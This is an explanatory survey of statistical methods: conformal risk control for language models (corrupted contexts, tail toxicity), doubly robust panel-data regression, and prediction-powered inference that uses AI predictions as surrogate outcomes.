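*Controlling the Risk of Corrupted Contexts for Language Models via Early-Exiting* (Wynn, Jazbec and colleagues, 2025) applies Learn then Test to language models that receive misleading material in a prompt, such as wrongly labelled examples. A language model processes a prompt in layers, and bad examples do most of their harm in the later layers. The method therefore lets the model answer from an intermediate layer once its confidence passes a threshold λ. If its confidence never passes λ, the system ignores the added material and answers the question alone.

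The loss is the model's error with the added material minus its error without it, so the loss is negative when the material helps. The average loss both rises and falls as λ changes, so they chose Learn then Test. They tried five models, all small by current standards, on nine tasks, and the risk stayed within the limit throughout.

On a question-answering task, the system fell back to the question alone for 3.0% of misleading passages and 0.9% of helpful ones. When it did so for a misleading passage, the fallback answer was better 71% of the time.

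Helpful and harmful cases can offset each other in this average. If good material raises accuracy by ten points on half the prompts and bad material lowers it by ten points on the other half, the measured risk is zero. Wynn and colleagues acknowledge a tradeoff between the two groups and suggest controlling the risk for each separately in future work. They write in their impact statement that the method improves safety on average but gives no strong guarantee for individual worst-case prompts.

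### How far the guarantee supports safe deployment

*Learn then Test* describes knowledge of a model's likely failures as "critical for safe deployment", and its method supplies some of that knowledge. A hospital that calibrates its model with the method has a tested limit on a stated error rate, which is better evidence than the model's own confidence scores. But the limit applies only to the average of the chosen loss, on cases like those in the calibration data.

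The five authors warn that under an average guarantee, "all the errors may occur in one pathological bin". In the scan example, the model could misread every scan from a group that makes up 5% of patients and still meet the 10% limit. A new scanner or a different mix of patients could also raise the error rate, and the original calibration would not show it. If the hospital counts wrong readings but not delays in treatment, the guarantee does not cover delays.

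Rare disasters are a further problem because bounding their rate takes a lot of data. To certify an error rate below 10% with 90% confidence, a hospital needs at least 22 scans, even if the model gets all of them right. To certify with the same confidence that a catastrophic error happens less than once in a million cases, it would need about 2.3 million cases without one.

Lei has also worked on the related problem of severe harms that an average can hide. *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2025), which Lei wrote with three co-authors, presents a method for limiting the average toxicity of the worst responses, for instance the worst tenth. If nine responses in ten score 0 for toxicity and the tenth scores 0.9, the overall average is 0.09, but the average of the worst tenth is 0.9.

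The method samples responses from a language model one at a time until an automatic rater scores one below a cutoff. Human ratings on a calibration set of prompts determine the cutoff, so the result remains valid even if the automatic scores differ greatly from human judgement. The risk is monotone because a stricter cutoff never admits a worse response, so Chen and colleagues build on the earlier risk-controlling prediction sets instead of Learn then Test.

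They tested it on 10,000 prompts with Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023. It kept the toxicity of the worst responses within the limit and needed fewer attempts per prompt than two more conservative methods. An existing toxicity model was used in place of human raters, and a deliberately biased version of it served as the automatic rater. The theorem for the main method is asymptotic, although the introduction describes the guarantee as finite-sample. The guarantee also covers only prompts from the same population as the calibration set, so it may not hold when users try to provoke toxic answers.

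This paper appears to be the closest Lei has come to writing about AI alignment. A web search found no statement by Lei alone on AI safety, alignment or regulation.

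## Causal inference and econometrics: panel data and AI predictions

Lei's intervals for individual treatment effects compare people who received a treatment with people who did not. Economists who study a policy often have panel data, which are repeated observations of the same units over several periods, so they can also compare each unit with its own past. Their standard tool is the two-way fixed-effects regression:

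*Y*ᵢₜ = αᵢ + λₜ + τ*W*ᵢₜ + error.

Here *Y*ᵢₜ is the outcome of unit *i* in period *t*, and *W*ᵢₜ is 1 if the unit is treated in that period and 0 otherwise. The unit effect αᵢ captures differences between units that stay constant over time, and the period effect λₜ captures changes over time that are common to all units. The coefficient τ is the effect of the treatment.

Suppose average sales rise from 10 to 16 in towns that adopt a policy and from 8 to 11 in towns that don't. The unit effects account for the initial gap between the two groups. The period effect is the rise of 3 in the towns without the policy, and the estimate of τ is the extra rise in the towns with it, 6 − 3 = 3.

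This assumes that the adopting towns would also have gained 3 without the policy, which is called the parallel trends assumption. The data can't confirm this assumption, because nobody can observe how those towns would have changed without the policy.

### Two ways to get the wrong answer

The assumption fails if adoption depends on how fast a town is growing. Suppose the policy's true effect is 1.5, and that without it the fast-growing half of towns would gain 5 and the slow-growing half 2.5. If 80% of the fast-growing towns and 20% of the slow-growing ones adopt the policy, the adopters gain 6 on average and the others gain 3. These are the figures above, so the regression estimate is twice the true effect.

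Even with parallel trends, the regression can mislead when effects differ. Suppose sales would stay at 10 everywhere without the policy. Early adopters start in year 2 and gain 2 that year and 6 the next. Late adopters start in year 3 and gain 2. Sales are then 10, 12 and 16 for the early group and 10, 10 and 12 for the late group, a gap of 0, 2 and 4. The regression takes the gap in year 2, when only the early group has the policy, and subtracts the average gap in the other two years, when either both groups or neither has it. The estimated effect is therefore 2 − (0 + 4)/2 = 0, even though the policy raised sales in both groups.

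### Weights from a model of adoption

As a postdoc, Lei worked on these problems with Dmitry Arkhangelsky of CEMFI, a graduate school in Spain; Guido Imbens of Stanford, who shared the 2021 Nobel prize in economics for work on causal inference; and Xiaoman Luo, then a doctoral candidate at the University of California, Davis. They posted *Double-Robust Two-Way-Fixed-Effects Regression For Panel Data* (Arkhangelsky, Imbens and colleagues, 2021) in July 2021, and *Quantitative Economics* published it in 2024. Their estimator keeps the regression but weights each unit using a model of which units adopt the treatment and when.

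With two periods, the inverse-probability weights that Lei and Candès used for patients are enough. In the growth example, the weights give adopters and non-adopters the same mix of fast and slow towns. The weighted average gain is (6.5 + 4)/2 = 5.25 for adopters and (5 + 2.5)/2 = 3.75 for non-adopters, and the difference is the true effect of 1.5.

With more periods, the weights depend on a unit's whole treatment path, and plain inverse probabilities no longer work in general. The weight becomes

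target share of the path ÷ the unit's probability of taking that path.

If there are three periods and no unit ever drops the treatment, there are four possible treatment paths. Plain inverse weighting would give each path a target share of 1/4, but Arkhangelsky and colleagues show that these equal shares give the wrong average effect when effects differ. One set of shares that works is 1/3 for units that never adopt, 1/6 for each of the two groups that adopt partway through, and 1/3 for units treated from the start. Never-adopters and always-treated units get larger shares because never-adopters are the only comparison group in the last period and always-treated units are the only treated group in the first.

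No weights work in the example with early and late adopters, because it has neither of those outer groups. The method also assumes that treatment affects only the current period's outcome, and that every unit has a real chance of taking each path in the target. A training scheme whose benefits build up with each year of participation would violate the first assumption.

### If one model is wrong, or both

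Like the conformal intervals for observational data, the estimator is doubly robust. As the number of units grows, it converges to the average effect if either the adoption model or the regression is right. If the adoption model is right, trends don't have to be parallel and effects can differ freely between units and periods. The regression condition is more restrictive, since it requires the treatment to have the same effect on every unit in every period.

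If both models are wrong, the bias depends on the product of their errors. Halving both errors cuts that product to a quarter, so two roughly correct models can give a good estimate, though two badly wrong ones may not. Valid confidence intervals also require the product to shrink faster than 1/√*n*, where *n* is the number of units.

Arkhangelsky and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations in each of three settings, with 10,000 units and four periods. The ordinary regression was biased in all three, and plain inverse weighting was biased in the two where effects varied. The new estimator was unbiased throughout, and its 95% intervals contained the true effect 95.1%, 95.0% and 94.8% of the time. In these simulations the estimator used the true adoption probabilities, which an economist studying a real policy has to estimate.

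The first of two applications concerns medical cannabis laws and deaths from opioid overdoses in US states. In 2014, Marcus Bachhuber and colleagues used the ordinary regression and found that the laws were associated with fewer deaths between 1999 and 2010. Chelsea Shover and colleagues extended the data to 2017 and found the opposite association, which they thought was spurious. The weighted estimator gives no significant effect for any end date from 2008 to 2017, partly because its intervals are wider. For end dates from 2013 on, its estimates are close to those from the ordinary regression.

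The other application uses OpenTable restaurant data for 36 states in the first two weeks after Washington state declared a COVID-19 emergency on February 29, 2020. The adoption model uses a state's confirmed cases, hospital beds and Democratic vote share to predict when it declares its own emergency. A declaration lowered the number of seated diners, relative to the year before, by an estimated 4.01 percentage points with weighting and 1.1 points with ordinary regression. The 95% intervals, −8.63 to 0.61 and −4.28 to 2.09, overlap widely and both include zero. Data from 36 states aren't enough to tell which estimate is closer to the truth.

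### Predictions in place of outcomes

In that work the missing information is what would have happened without a policy. In other studies the outcome itself is missing for most cases because it is expensive to measure. Medical researchers have long used surrogate outcomes, cheaper measurements that stand in for the outcome they care about, such as immune-cell counts in HIV trials. In *Predictions as Surrogates* (2026), first released in 2025 and since published in *Biometrika*, Wenlong Ji, Lei and Tijana Zrnic treat AI models' predictions as surrogates.

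The paper builds on prediction-powered inference (PPI), which combines a few true outcomes with many model predictions and corrects for the predictions' errors. Zrnic introduced PPI in 2023 with Angelopoulos, Bates, Jordan and Clara Fannjiang. Suppose a researcher wants to know what share of online comments are hostile. People label a small random sample, and a language model scores those comments and a much larger set that nobody has labelled. The true share in the labelled sample is 0.60. The model's scores average 0.70 on the same comments and 0.66 on the unlabelled ones. The PPI estimate is

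0.60 − (0.70 − 0.66) = 0.56.

The model scores the labelled comments 0.04 higher on average than the rest, which suggests that the sample happened to contain too many hostile comments, so PPI lowers the estimate accordingly. The model's overestimate of 0.10 cancels out because it raises both averages equally.

The predictions make estimates more precise. If they are on the right scale and explain a share *R*² of the variation in the outcome, and the unlabelled set is very large, *n* true outcomes give an effective sample size of about *n*/(1 − *R*²). Wei and Zhu (2026), in *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys*, point out that even an *R*² of 0.10 is equivalent to 11% more interviews. Across 83 questions from two large US surveys, they found gains of about 7–12% for averages with conventional prediction models, and smaller gains with language models.

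### What recalibration changes

Plain PPI takes the model's scores at face value. Recalibration replaces each score with the average true outcome for cases that received it. Suppose the model in the example gives only three scores:

| Model's score | Truly hostile, among labelled | Share of labelled comments | Share of unlabelled comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 40% | 15% | 20% |
| 0.6 | 40% | 45% | 45% |
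| 1.0 | 90% | 40% | 35% |

These figures reproduce the averages of 0.60, 0.70 and 0.66. In the table, a score of 0.6 also means the same as a score of 0.2. After recalibration the scores become 0.4, 0.4 and 0.9, which average 0.60 on the labelled comments and 0.575 on the others. The new estimate is 0.60 − (0.60 − 0.575) = 0.575.

An earlier refinement called PPI++ multiplies the correction by a single number, which scales all the scores together, so it can't account for two different scores meaning the same thing. If the unlabelled set is very large and the frequencies in the labelled data hold generally, plain PPI raises the effective sample size here by about 21%, PPI++ by 24% and recalibration by 33%.

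Recalibration can also use information that was not among the model's inputs. For example, if a model interprets X-rays without data on the patients' ages, and its errors differ between old and young patients, recalibration can correct each age group separately. For a regression coefficient, Ji and colleagues recalibrate the terms of the equation that defines it. For common regressions, this amounts to recalibrating the predictions.

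To limit overfitting, the method splits the labelled cases into three parts. It uses one part to make a rough first estimate, another to train the recalibration model, and the third, along with the unlabelled data, for the final calculation. The parts then swap roles, and the method averages the three results. Without the split, a flexible model would fit the labelled cases better than the unlabelled ones, which would distort the comparison between them.

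### Why bad predictions do little harm

Recalibrated PPI also multiplies its correction by a factor, which it estimates from how closely the recalibrated predictions track the true outcomes. For an average, the variance of the estimate in large samples is

(Var(*Y*)/*n*) × [1 − ρ²*N*/(*n* + *N*)],

where *n* and *N* are the numbers of labelled and unlabelled cases and ρ is the correlation between the true outcomes and the recalibrated predictions. Var(*Y*)/*n* is the variance from the labelled cases alone. The bracket can't exceed 1, so the predictions can't make the estimate less precise. If they are worthless, ρ is zero, the factor shrinks towards zero, and the method falls back on the labelled average.

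Most of this theory is older than PPI. Ji and colleagues credit James Robins and others with the best possible correction, in 1994, and Yi-Hau Chen and Hung Chen with the safeguard against bad surrogates, in 2000. They present their own contribution as a practical way to achieve that correction with any machine-learning method.

They tested it on three datasets for which all the true outcomes were known, and hid most of those outcomes. The table shows how many true outcomes each method needed to reach the narrowest interval they report.

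| Application | True outcomes alone | PPI++ | Recalibrated PPI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays: age and fluid around the lungs | 7,704 | 7,602 | 7,164 |
| News comments: identity groups and toxicity | 2,075 | 1,847 | 1,739 |
| Wine reviews: price and rating | 2,744 | 2,625 | 2,163 |

Recalibration raised the effective sample size by about 8%, 19% and 27% compared with using true outcomes alone, and by about 6%, 6% and 21% compared with PPI++. The wine example gained most because a small language model, GPT-5.4 nano, sorted the reviews into only five categories, from "very bad" to "very good", and most reviews could fit one of the top two. The tasters' scores ranged from 80 to 100.

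The guarantee holds only in the limit of large samples and can fail in actual ones. For the widest X-ray interval in the comparison, recalibrated PPI needed 4,315 cases, more than the 3,955 needed with the labelled data alone. Van der Laan and van der Laan (2026), in *"Calibeating" Prediction-Powered Inference*, propose a simpler recalibration for estimating an average, using a curve that never falls as the model's score rises. It needs no tuning, and in large samples no other such curve gives a more precise estimate.

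In *Prediction-Powered Inference Across Many Tasks for AI Evaluation & Social Science Research*, Emmenegger, Stahler and Podimata (2026) build on recalibrated PPI for studies where labels are scarce. They consider splitting the labels impractical when each question has only a handful, so they learn the recalibration from related questions and use the target question's own labels only for the correction. If the questions are unrelated, the intervals get wider but stay valid in large samples. They also prove that borrowing from other questions can beat PPI++ only if the relationship between predictions and truth is not a straight line, as in the three-score example. In a case study, they examined whether chatbots gave different answers about the 2024 US election depending on what a prompt said about the user, and the borrowed recalibration narrowed the intervals considerably.

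### A good predictor can be a poor surrogate

In *Artificial intelligence surrogates for treatment effect estimation with before-and-after data*, Dean, Neufeld and colleagues (2026) warn that AI predictions can mislead when used as surrogates for health outcomes, as other surrogates have. For example, the heart drugs flecainide and encainide suppressed minor irregular heartbeats, but patients who took them were more likely to die. The researchers study a design in which a model trained on untreated patients predicts heart failure from recordings of the heart's electrical activity. The estimated effect of a drug is the change in predicted risk between recordings made before and after treatment. This works only if the recording captures every way in which the drug changes the risk.

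In two simulations by Dean and colleagues, the model predicts equally well, with an *R*² of 0.807, but the uncorrected estimate has a bias of −0.217 in one and −0.010 in the other. The bias is large when the model's data imprecisely measure the one factor that the treatment changes, and small when they imprecisely measure a factor that the treatment doesn't affect. Adding true outcomes for 5% of the cases and applying a PPI correction reduced the large bias to −0.009, while the other stayed small, at −0.015.

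The warning therefore applies to predictions that replace outcomes altogether. Recalibrated PPI always uses a random sample of true outcomes from the population under study, and in large samples a poor surrogate makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it. Estimating a drug's effect requires that sample to include true outcomes under treatment. The usual conditions for causal inference still apply, since PPI can't correct for unmeasured differences between treated and untreated patients.

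The protection disappears if the labelled cases are not a random sample, for instance if outcomes exist only for patients who came back to the clinic. Unequal chances of selection are fine as long as the researcher sets them. In *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing*, Gao, Hu and colleagues (2026) ask people to label the least predictable cases more often and weight each label by the inverse of its known selection probability. On data from Chatbot Arena, where people compare chatbots' answers, this method needed about 870 human labels to reach a set precision, compared with about 1,100 for the best competing method.
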